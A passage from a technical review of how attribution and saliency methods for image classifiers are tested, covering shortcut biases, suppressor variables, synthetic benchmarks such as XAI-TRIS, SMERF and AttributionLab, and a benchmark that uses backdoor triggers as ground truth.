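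Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with the bias in only half of the training samples. Accuracy on unbiased images was then 82% without debiasing and 83% with either penalty, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen no problem. When they reversed the association between patches and labels, accuracy was 41% without debiasing, 46% with presence debiasing and 64% with both penalties. The second penalty helped a vision transformer less, raising its accuracy on the reversed images from 56% to 60%.

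### How much of the bias remains

Penalizing both scores does not stop patches from affecting the network's answers. Adding a patch to malignant images lowers accuracy from 88% to 43%, so it changes the answer for at least 45% of them. A clinic that used this network would miss more than half of the cancers photographed beside a patch. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalty "successfully removes the bias" because the network's 81% accuracy equals that of a network trained without patches, but they measured this accuracy on images without patches, where the effect of a patch cannot be seen.

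The networks also make different errors despite their equal averages. Half of the evaluation images are malignant. When no image has a patch, the network trained with both penalties classifies 57% of the images as malignant, and the network trained without patches classifies 47% as malignant. This difference is consistent with a missing patch still counting as mild evidence of cancer, but it is only suggestive because the individual accuracies varied by up to 7 points between runs.

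The choice of λ also favours the result, because Hesse and colleagues picked the value that performed best on unbiased data, which a developer with a naturally biased dataset may not have.

Some of the remaining 45-point gap might not come from a learned bias, because a network that had never seen a coloured patch might also misjudge a lesion next to one. Hesse and colleagues did not test their patch-free network on patched images, but Nauta and colleagues had run a similar control on the real ISIC data. They replaced the patches in the training images with generated skin and retrained the classifier. They then inserted patches into malignant test images and measured sensitivity, the proportion of malignant lesions that the classifier detects. The original classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The retrained classifier's sensitivity also fell, from 0.839 to 0.512, although it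 had been trained without patches.

Filling the same areas with generated skin caused no comparable fall, so the patches were not simply hiding the lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were too unlike the training data for the classifier to handle reliably. If the same applied to the debiased network, bias would not be needed to explain a drop of about 33 points.

Later evidence makes this less likely. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images and measured the average change in a network's output per step. The change was 0.0053 for a ResNet18 trained on patched benign images, whose prediction flipped to "healthy", and 0.0006 for one trained without patches. The ratio between the two figures was even larger in three other architectures.

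The two studies may disagree because they trained their networks differently. Nauta and colleagues froze the feature layers of a network trained on everyday photographs and adapted only the final layers, while Penzel and Denzler fine-tuned theirs on skin images. Penzel and Denzler also found that networks with the original weights usually reacted more to patches than networks fine-tuned on patch-free skin images, perhaps because colour helps in recognising everyday objects. Frozen layers would keep that sensitivity. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, and their debiased network had seen patches during training, so most of its 45-point gap is probably bias that the penalties failed to remove. Testing their patch-free network on patched malignant images would show whether this is correct.

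### Sheep without their red square

An attribution map can also fail to explain a mistake caused by a missing artifact. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep images only in the training set. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when it was missing. For one misclassified image, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. A developer might conclude that something about the animal looked like a cow.

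Their alternative looks for the explanation in the training data. For a test image and a training image, they compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to its weights, which gives the direction in which each image would push the network during training. The cosine between these two gradients measures the training image's influence:

S = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

If S is high, a training step on one image would also reduce the error on the other. Differentiating S with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of which pixels affect the influence most. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

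Bacha and George's claim that the square is invisible to any method that analyses only the test image is true of Grad-CAM but too strong in general. The square always occupied the same corner, so a method that compares the test image with marked ones could give that corner credit, as SHAP could with the watermark. But the map would highlight ordinary background, and the developer would still have to guess what was missing from it, whereas the training image shows the square itself.

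Their scored experiment instead tests errors caused by the presence of a patch. They put a coloured patch on a varying proportion of the dogs in a dataset of dogs, ships and cars, and then examined ships with the patch, which the network mistook for dogs. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the brightest pixels in the influence maps fell inside it. This supports the method for such errors, but the evidence for errors caused by absence is the sheep example.

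In the same experiment, the network soon began to mistake patched ships for dogs, but it kept recognising dogs without the patch until almost all the training dogs had one. This matches the odds in the skin data, where a missing patch is weak evidence of malignancy unless nearly every benign image has one.

### Scoring a map of something absent

An experimenter can score attribution to a missing artifact within the image if the artifact could appear in only a small range of positions. The mask is then the joint effective region, and the attribution share is a suitable score. The attribution method must also be able to credit pixels for the artifact's absence, which Integrated Gradients cannot do for black pixels with a black baseline.

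If the artifact can appear anywhere, as the green pixel can, the joint region covers the whole image and every map gets a perfect share. Non-target attribution avoids this because the mask only has to cover the artifact in an image that contains it. The score must account for the sign of the attribution, which the ordinary attribution share ignores. For instance, it could measure how much of the total negative attribution falls on the artifact.

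Establishing the ground truth also requires showing that the score being explained falls when the artifact appears. High accuracy after label reassignment does not show this, because a watermark may reverse the decision by raising the "positive" score while leaving the "negative" score unchanged, as in classifier A. Explaining the "negative" score minus the "positive" score is safer, because adding the watermark must lower this difference for any photograph that the network classifies correctly both with and without the watermark.

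The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. If it is the same photograph without its watermark, Integrated Gradients will put all the attribution on the watermark whatever the network has learned, and every network will pass the test.

A non-target map describes how a class score responds to an artifact in other images. It does not directly explain why the network called a particular unpatched lesion malignant. To investigate that, a developer can add a patch to the image and see whether the answer changes, but only after discovering that patches matter. Maps of malignant images are unlikely to reveal this because none of those images contains a patch, but maps of the "malignant" score on benign images might, because patches do appear there.

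## Pixels that carry no label information but still help

In the bird experiments, Attr% counted all attribution outside the joint effective region as misplaced. But pixels there can help a network detect the artifact even when they carry no information about the label. Such pixels act as suppressor variables, which improve prediction only by cancelling noise in other features. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution map that highlights them is wrong.

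### A feature that only cancels noise

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem with two features. The label Y is +1 or −1, equally often, and

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise. They are independent of the label but correlated with each other, so X₂ says nothing about Y. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best classifier for this problem. It answers with the sign of w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where

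w₁ = α, w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, α = 1 / √(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise and c is the correlation. The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. Apart from the scaling, the classifier computes X₁ − 1.01 X₂. The best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is 1.01 X₂, so the subtraction removes most of the noise from X₁, reducing the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. Accuracy is about 87% with X₁ alone, 50% with X₂ alone, and about 97% with both features.

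Suppose the label is −1, H₁ is 1.3 and X₂ is 1.0. Then X₁ is 0.3, and a classifier that uses only X₁ wrongly predicts +1. The classifier that uses both features computes 0.3 − 1.01 = −0.71 and correctly predicts −1. Once X₁ is known, a high X₂ is evidence that noise produced X₁'s value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once their common effect is known.

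Haufe and colleagues also give an even simpler example:

X₁ = Y − X₂

X₂ is again independent of the label. The best classifier adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives X₁ a score of −2 and X₂ a score of 3, so 60% of the absolute attribution goes to X₂, which does not predict the label on its own.

In both examples, the classifier gives X₂ a large weight, which makes its output statistically independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to say that such a classifier "uses" X₂. They expect suppressors to be common in real data. For instance, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to adjust the reading.

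### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement that rules out attribution to suppressors. A method has the statistical association property if a significant non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature, taken alone, is associated with the label:

feature j gets a non-zero score ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The implication holds in only one direction, so a method must not highlight a feature that doesn't predict the label, but it may leave out one that does, since the model may not use it.

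Many popular methods violate this property. These are the scores for the input X₁ = 0.3 and X₂ = 1.0, with the variances and correlation as before:

| Method | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.21 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | 0.21 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, correlations taken into account | −0.13 | −0.37 |
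| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME fits a linear model to a classifier that is already linear, so its scores are roughly proportional to the gradient. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and counterfactual explanations also give X₂ some importance.

For Shapley values, the result depends on the value function, which defines what a set of features is worth. The usual version of SHAP replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the known ones. The version that respects correlations still gives X₂ a score of −0.37. This is the average of two cases: revealing X₂ first leaves the expected output at zero, and revealing it after X₁ changes the expected output by −0.74. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also examine a value function that scores each feature by its weight times its correlation with the label. X₂ scores zero because it has no correlation with the label. But when they apply a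 related formula with a separate model for each set of features, X₂ gets a non-zero score again.

Pattern, an earlier method by Haufe, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. X₂ scores zero because the classifier has removed from its output everything that varies with X₂.

Deletion tests cannot settle which of these maps is right. Shuffling the values of X₂ among the inputs lowers accuracy from 97% to 81%, so methods that highlight X₂ score well on the test. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues conclude that such tests have the same flaw as the methods they are supposed to check. Someone who wants to know what the classifier computes could reply that it really does depend on X₂.

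*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) extended the example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depends on the label appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label appears in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore carries no label information, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

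They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and used AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) to measure how well each method's scores separated pixels with a signal from pixels without one. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME stayed at about 0.6, while Pattern came close to 1. Some methods, including Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor.

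These scores don't show that LIME misdescribed the classifiers, because the benchmark's ground truth is based on the data. In the two-feature example, that ground truth would contain only X₁, although both features influence the model, so even a perfect description of the model would score below the maximum.

### Shapes in correlated noise

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues with T and L shapes, tests whether suppressors also mislead methods applied to non-linear networks. Each image mixes a shape with a background:

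image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

The background is white noise, correlated noise or an ImageNet photograph. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Correlated noise is white noise blurred heavily, so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. A pixel just outside a shape therefore shows roughly what the noise is like inside it, which makes the outside pixel a suppressor.

Each dataset has 40,000 images. In the simplest task, the T or the L appears in a fixed place. Another task multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the two, and a third moves and rotates the shapes. In the fourth, an XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match.

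Clark and colleagues looked for a value of α at which average accuracy reached at least 80%. These are the values they chose, with the accuracy of a small fully connected network:

| Task | α in white noise | Accuracy | α in correlated noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes, added | 0.03 | 87.9% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
| Fixed shapes, multiplied | 0.64 | 85.8% | 0.04 | 89.2% |
| Moving shapes | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
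| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

In three of the four tasks, the network did better in correlated noise even though the shapes were fainter. One would expect this if the network used the surrounding pixels to cancel the noise.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of classifier. They also included four baselines that ignore the classifier: two edge-detection filters, random scores and the image itself. Their importance mass accuracy is essentially Attr%. Another metric, based on the earth mover's distance, also takes into account how far misplaced attribution lies from the shape:

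score = 1 − (least cost of moving the attribution onto the mask) / (largest distance between two pixels)

Attribution just outside the shape therefore worsens the score only a little, far less than attribution in the opposite corner. The third metric, precision, takes as many top-scoring pixels as there are pixels in the mask and counts how many fall inside it.

The methods usually scored lower in correlated noise than in white noise. The difference in importance mass was clearest for the moving shapes. A Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods for moving shapes and the XOR task in correlated noise. No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

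Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. But the shapes in correlated noise were also fainter in most tasks, which could also explain the drop, since many methods assign more importance to conspicuous structure. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, ran a cleaner test on a smaller version of the XOR task. They fixed α at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. The existing methods got worse as the share of correlated noise grew, which supports the suppressor explanation.

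But suppression does not explain every high score on an uninformative feature. A translucent watermark that covers part of an animal can be a suppressor, because a network that detects the watermark can discount it. *Feature salience* tested this with networks trained on watermarks that were equally common on cats and dogs. If suppression were the main cause of the attribution, the watermark should have received more attribution in these networks than in networks trained without watermarks, but it received less under all five methods.

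### When no single pixel predicts the label

The XOR task shows a problem with the statistical association property. The T is bright in half of the images of each class and dark in the other half, and so is the L. The label depends only on whether the two shapes match, so no pixel on its own is associated with it. Read literally, the property would rule out attribution to every pixel, including those the network must use.

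The mask Clark and colleagues use for this task does not match the definition based on statistical association, although they state that it does. The mask is reasonable only because they also accept features that are associated with the label "by construction". Wilming, Budding and colleagues had considered such a definition, based on how the data arise, but kept the statistical one because it is easier to test. They regarded cases where the two differ as "rather irrelevant in practice".

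Extending the property to groups of features does not easily solve the problem. On its own, a pixel in the T has no association with the label, but it gains one once the L is known. The same is true of the suppressor X₂ once X₁ is known, so a rule that admits every feature that becomes informative in combination with others admits suppressors too. *cc-Shapley* likewise notes that interactions can create information that no variable carries alone.

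An experimenter can tell the two cases apart because they drew the T based on the label and the noise independently of it. A developer with a natural dataset usually doesn't know which features depend on the label, and would need to make assumptions about what causes what.

### Removing suppressors from the map

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, adapts Pattern to non-linear models. It explains one input in three steps:

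1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, as LIME does. Call its weights w.
2. Take real training examples, give more weight to those close to the input, and compute the linear model's output ỹ = w · x for each.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with that output: aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate.

The method uses ỹ instead of the true label because the aim is still to explain the model. A suppressor can have a large weight in step 1 but hardly vary with ỹ in step 3.

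Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with two signals s₁ and s₂ and a distractor d, all independent:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the input (3, 0, 1), the gradient w is proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets the same attribution as x₁. The gradient always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with ỹ is the variance of d times this sum, so it is also zero. PatternLocal therefore gives x₃ a score of zero, and its scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0).

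This derivation assumes that covariances near the input match those in the whole dataset, which holds only if the neighbourhood is very wide. If the signals and the distractor all have a variance of 1, and the weights in step 2 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to (0.58, 0.92, 0.17). The suppressor's share then falls from 25% to 10% rather than to zero. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, and PatternLocal returns the original weights. The user therefore has to balance how local the explanation is against how well it removes suppressors.

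On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR task and on moving shapes, but for moving shapes in correlated noise it was no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. The comparison also favours PatternLocal somewhat, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the correct masks of a validation set. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several other methods had none. A developer looking for an unknown artifact has no masks to tune against.

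The results on brain scans are weaker. Gjølbye and colleagues used scans with artificial lesions, and the network had to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. Only 3% of PatternLocal's attribution fell on the lesions, compared with 11% for Integrated Gradients. When they kept only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance. Its share on the lesions rose to 17% and that of Integrated Gradients to 46%, though with large differences between scans. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

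A method based on covariance can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a cancer classifier uses only the tumour, but timestamps are more common on scans with cancer. The timestamp then varies with the classifier's output, so Pattern gives it a positive score. This violates even the weak requirement of Zhou and colleagues that an explanation should not highlight features the model does not use. PatternLocal can make the same mistake, because it also relies on covariance with an output. This is a serious fault for a developer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the timestamp.

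### Dimmed centres and faint watermarks

Clark and colleagues object that most earlier benchmarks leave out realistic correlations between the informative part of an image and its background. Photographs naturally contain such correlations, so the bird experiments of Zhou and colleagues probably included suppressors, although their scoring does not account for them.

One of their artifacts darkens the inside of a circle. The joint effective region is the circle, but a photograph taken at dusk may also have a dark centre, so comparing the centre with its surroundings is a better test than using the centre alone. Suppose the average brightness of the centre and that of the surroundings each vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 units, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. The artifact lowers the brightness of the centre by 20 units. A classifier that uses only the centre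 is right 69% of the time. One that subtracts 0.95 times the brightness of the surroundings from that of the centre is right almost 95% of the time.

The gradients of this second classifier are 1 for the centre and −0.95 for the surroundings, so a correct gradient map has an attribution share of 1 / 1.95, or 51%. The classifier's accuracy still depends on the artifact, as the argument from label reassignment requires, but the share for a perfect map is far below the expected value of close to 1.

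A faint watermark raises the same problem, since its slightly brightened letters stand out only against the surrounding pixels. The effect on the score is probably smaller, because Zhou and colleagues drew the region as a whole rectangle, which includes the pixels between the letters and many of those around them. The region for the darkened circle stops at the circle's edge, so it leaves out the surrounding pixels that the circle is compared with. These examples show that a low share of attribution inside the region can be correct, but not how much of the attribution outside the region in the bird experiments came from such comparisons.

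### Two readings of the same attribution

Haufe and colleagues would count the attribution on the surroundings as a false positive, mainly because of how people read attribution maps. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees that sex is "important" may conclude that it affects the risk of disease, or may reject a sound model because sex seems irrelevant to the disease.

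They also argue that testing features one at a time misrepresents the model. The centre of a photograph and its surroundings normally brighten together, which hardly changes the output of the classifier that compares them. The output changes a lot only if someone alters the surroundings alone, which produces a picture unlike those the classifier learned from.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposing position, that the map should describe the model. If the surroundings change while the centre stays the same, the output changes, so a map that leaves the surroundings dark omits part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues make this an axiom, requiring a non-zero score for a feature whenever an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. In the example X₁ = Y − X₂, compare the input (−2, 3) with the baseline (−2, 0). The outputs are 1 and −2, and only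 X₂ differs, so the axiom requires credit for X₂. The statistical association property forbids that credit, so no method can satisfy both.

Including suppressors on the map is also useful in practice. The two-feature classifier is 97% accurate only while the noise in X₁ and X₂ stays correlated. If the correlation disappears after deployment, perhaps because someone replaces one of two sensors, accuracy falls to 81%, which is worse than the 87% available from X₁ alone. A map that gave X₂ no credit would not show this weakness. Similarly, the comparing classifier could fail on pictures from a camera that darkens their edges.

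The surroundings belong in a ground truth based on the model but not in one based on the data, so which side is right depends on which of the two the question concerns. Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation may be correct in several senses, but their hiring example shows why describing the model alone may not be enough. A model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, and a faithful map looks much the same in both cases. Most of the evidence on suppressors comes from one circle of researchers, since Haufe co-authored XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal and both papers led by Wilming, though anyone can check the two-feature example by hand.

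### What a benchmark should report

If label reassignment has made everything outside the joint effective region uninformative, a benchmark can use the region unchanged to measure how well attributions agree with the label information in the data. It should describe the result in those terms and report the attribution share alongside the share a random map would get. A low score then means that users who take highlighted pixels to be predictive will often be wrong, but the method may still have described the network correctly.

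A benchmark meant to test what the model relies on needs a further measurement. The tester can keep the region of a test image, replace everything outside it with the same part of another photograph, and record how much the class score changes. If the score hardly changes over many replacements, attribution outside the region is an error by either standard. If it changes a lot, the tester should report that change alongside the attribution share and should not expect a share close to 1. The composite images will look unnatural, so this test may overstate how much the surroundings matter in ordinary photographs. Slightly changing the brightness of the surroundings would be a gentler test.

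The choice of artifact can also reduce the problem. An opaque square with a fixed black-and-white pattern looks the same in every photograph, so a network gains little from comparing it with its surroundings. A network is more likely to make that comparison when the artifact is a darkened circle or a translucent watermark. A benchmark that uses both kinds could report their scores separately, because a method that scores well on the opaque square but poorly on the circle may be describing the network correctly in both cases.

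For practical use, Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that a conventional map highlights and that are also associated with the label. In the X-ray example, this would keep a timestamp that the classifier uses, along with dropping the surroundings that only help the classifier read it and any timestamp that the classifier doesn't use. A developer looking for artifacts would probably find the shorter list easier to check. The full map is still worth keeping, because it shows the classifier's dependence on the surroundings, which could make it fail on a new scanner.

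## Letters, boxes and hand-set weights: models whose rule is known

High accuracy on the watermarked birds showed that a network used the watermark, but not how it combined the watermark with anything else. A network that recognises baseball bats might look for the bat, for a hitter and a glove together, or for the glove only when there is a hitter. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) use this example to argue that tests of attribution methods should include rules involving several objects. For their benchmark, SMERF, they train small networks to follow such rules and check that the networks do so.

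### Twelve kinds of image

SMERF's images measure 64 by 64 pixels and show white objects on a black background. An image can have an A, a B or no letter, with or without a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and with or without a small box (4 by 4 pixels), which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Each object's position is random. Kim and colleagues generate many images of each combination, label them according to a chosen rule, and train a convolutional network on them. They then measure its accuracy separately on new images of each combination.

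Suppose the rule is "positive only if both boxes are present". If the network classifies images with only the large box as negative and images with both boxes as positive, the small box must make the difference, because the two groups are otherwise alike. If adding a letter never changes the output, the output does not depend on the letter. In the experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, several rules fitted the data because no image showed a bird in front of bamboo. Here every combination occurs, so all networks that classify the twelve combinations correctly give the same outputs. The black background also has no noise for a network to cancel, unlike the correlated backgrounds in XAI-TRIS.

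Kim and colleagues used seven rules. Two simple rules depend on one object each: "positive if the large box is present" and "positive for B, negative for A". The five complex rules are the rule about both boxes and four conditional rules. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the simple rules and at least 96.8% for the rule about both boxes. It fell as low as 90% on one combination for a conditional rule, so the verification is less complete there.

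### A conditional rule

For each combination, Kim and colleagues list the objects that a map should focus on and those it should avoid. One conditional rule works as follows. If the large box is present, the small box decides: the label is positive if the small box is there and negative if it is not. If the large box is missing, the letter decides, with B positive and A negative. These are five of the combinations:

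| Objects in the image | Label | Focus on | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box, small box, B | Positive | Both boxes | B |
| Large box, B | Negative | Large box | B |
| Large box, A | Negative | Large box | A |
| Small box, B | Positive | B | Small box |
| B | Positive | B | None |

The lists assume that the network applies the rule in the order a person would state it, starting with the large box, but it might not. In the first row, the small box and the B together guarantee a positive label, because the small box makes the label positive if the large box is present, and the B does if it is missing. A network could therefore contain a unit that responds to the small box and the B together, and a correct map would then highlight the B. Accuracy on the twelve combinations cannot reveal such a unit, because the unit never changes an answer, so the tests only partly establish how the network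 reaches its answers.

The second row does not have this ambiguity, because the B would count towards a positive label and the label is negative. Yet 13 of the 15 methods (counting variants) did worst on this combination, and most gave the letter more attribution than the large box. Some of that attribution may be correct, since the letter can affect the network's score without changing its answer. But most methods did well when the letter decided the answer and the small box was the only other object, so they may highlight the letter whether or not it matters.

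### When the deciding object is missing

Under the rule about both boxes, nine of the twelve combinations are negative because at least one box is missing. For all nine, the object to focus on is "none", and Kim and colleagues do not compute a score for relevant objects on these images. "None" is accurate as a list of visible objects, but it leaves out the reason for the negative answer, which is the missing box.

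The joint effective region marked where a missing watermark would have been, but it would not help here because the boxes can appear almost anywhere. Leaving these images out is reasonable, but the scores for this rule then cover only the three positive combinations, so they cannot show whether a method would reveal that a model uses the absence of a box. If each box had a fixed position, the experimenter could mark the place left empty.

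The conditional rule has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because there is always some object to focus on. In the third row of the table, the large box and an A give a negative label. Removing the large box would leave the label negative, since the A would then determine it. Adding the small box would make the label positive. The small box's absence therefore matters at least as much as the large box's presence, but only the large box counts as correct.

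### Intersection over union

A common way to compare a map with a marked object is intersection over union, or IOU:

IOU = (number of pixels in both regions) / (number of pixels in either region)

To turn a map into a region, Kim and colleagues average it over the colour channels, blur it, and keep the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the relevant objects. If a fraction q of these pixels falls on the objects, the intersection is qK and the union is 2K − qK, so the IOU is q / (2 − q). They set the threshold for success at 0.5, which requires two thirds of the selected pixels to fall on the objects. Researchers often use the same threshold for natural photographs, and Kim and colleagues consider it lenient for images as simple as theirs.

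IOU uses the scores only to choose pixels. Kim and colleagues give the example of a map that assigns 1 to every pixel of the relevant object, 0.8 to every pixel of an irrelevant one, and 0.001 to the background. The relevant object has 247 pixels, so the 247 highest scores all fall on it. The IOU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one, although a viewer would see two bright objects. The attribution shares, 0.75 and 0.24, describe the map better.

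They therefore rely mainly on the attribution share, which they compute separately for relevant and irrelevant objects. A method succeeds on a combination if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. Chance is much less of a concern than with the birds, because the large box covers only 2.4% of the image.

### How the methods did on SMERF

On the simple rules, most methods passed the 0.5 threshold on average, by IOU and by attribution share. The gradient map, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation had low shares. On the complex rules, every method's average IOU was below 0.5. Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT still had average shares slightly above 0.5. (DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the pixels.)

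Results varied widely between combinations, which the averages don't show. Among images that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination for both simple rules. On the complex rules, only a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation succeeded on every such combination, and only for the rule about both boxes, which has just two of them. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every visible object under every rule, so a person could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

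Part of the success on simple rules comes from the black background. With a black baseline, all of Integrated Gradients' attribution must fall on the white objects, so if the relevant object is the only one in the image, its share of the attribution is 1 whatever the network has learned. Kim and colleagues found that the share on relevant objects fell as more objects appeared, which is almost unavoidable for such methods. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score was far below 0.5, even on the simple rules.

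The difference between simple and complex rules is harder to explain away, since it also appeared with the stadium backgrounds and in two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Large objects collect more attribution than small ones, which could distort the shares, but Kim and colleagues also compared the average attribution per pixel. By that measure, the irrelevant objects were still much brighter than the relevant ones in some combinations under complex rules.

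### Setting the weights by hand

Most tasks have too many combinations to test them all, and even testing every one leaves some doubt about what happens inside the network. Training does not guarantee which features a network uses, so *AttributionLab* sets the weights by hand.

In the main task, the network predicts the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background whose red, green and blue values are all 20 out of 255. About half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

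The network first has to recognise exact colours, using only additions and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number x, the expression

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N) is then 1 only when x equals N. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network runs one such detector on each of the pixel's three values, adds the results and subtracts 2. After a ReLU, the total is 1 if all three values match and 0 if any does not. Later layers add up these ones, so the score for orange is the number of orange pixels. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores for the four colours into probabilities.

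Some extra channels respond to any colour other than the patch colours and the background. They feed into the count through random connections, which imitates how unpredictably trained networks behave on unfamiliar images.

The ground truth gives +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other patch colours, and 0 to the background. Every coloured pixel adds one to a count, so a correct map should cover all of them. The benchmark therefore combines precision (the attribution share) with recall (how fully the map covers the relevant pixels). Recall would have been unfair in the bird experiments, where a network might use only part of the watermark.

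Even with hand-set weights, the ground truth depends on which output the map explains. If the four colours have 100, 98, 60 and 40 pixels, the winner's probability is about 0.88. One more pixel of the second colour lowers it to 0.73, while one more of the fourth has practically no effect. The equal values of −1 are correct for a comparison of pixel counts, but not for the winner's probability, which some of the tested maps explained.

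### What the colour-counting network revealed

One of the most useful findings concerns the baseline, a setting that users rarely question. Integrated Gradients failed the test with a black baseline (a combined score of 0.5) but passed with the true background colour. The two colours look almost the same, but black is outside this network's usual inputs and activates the extra channels.

LIME failed when one standard segmentation algorithm divided the image into patches, passed narrowly with another, and did better with SAM, a large model trained to outline objects. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with SHAP, located the coloured pixels well but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed when tested only on pixels that support the winning colour, although the blur from enlarging its coarse map lowered its precision.

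A second hand-set network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. Black is the true background here, and Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP were almost perfect. Methods that do badly on one known rule can thus do very well on another. *AttributionLab* treats its test only as a way to refute a method, because failing on one network disproves the claim that the method works on all networks of that kind, while passing is little evidence that it will work on the next one.

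### Triggers that override the picture

Hand-set networks are very different from the networks people want explained. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary trained networks and controls part of their rule with a backdoor attack, a technique from security research. In such an attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a target label. A picture of a ship with the trigger might get the label "aeroplane". The network learns to answer "aeroplane" whenever it detects the trigger, and classifies other images normally.

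Yang and colleagues propose four criteria for a reliable benchmark:

- The test should not change the network that it examines.
- The test images should resemble those the network learned from.
- There should be a ground truth against which to verify the attributions.
- The score should respond when the attributions change.

Retraining after deletion violates the first criterion, and deletion without retraining violates the second. The BackX paper rates its own benchmark above the alternatives on these criteria. The criteria are sensible, but researchers' ratings of their own benchmark are weak evidence.

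BackX replaces the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image with the same pixels from the original image. If the map highlights the trigger, the network should switch from the target label back to the original one. BackX also measures how much of the trigger the map highlights. The label change is a fairer measure for maps that highlight only the part of the trigger the network relies on, although a partly removed trigger is itself a slightly unfamiliar input.

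The ground truth is stronger than in the experiment with birds on sky, because the ship and the trigger point to different labels and the network almost always follows the trigger. But every prediction that BackX scores depends on a trigger that is present. When the network correctly labels an image "ship", it may also be relying on the trigger's absence, and BackX does not test whether an attribution map can show that.

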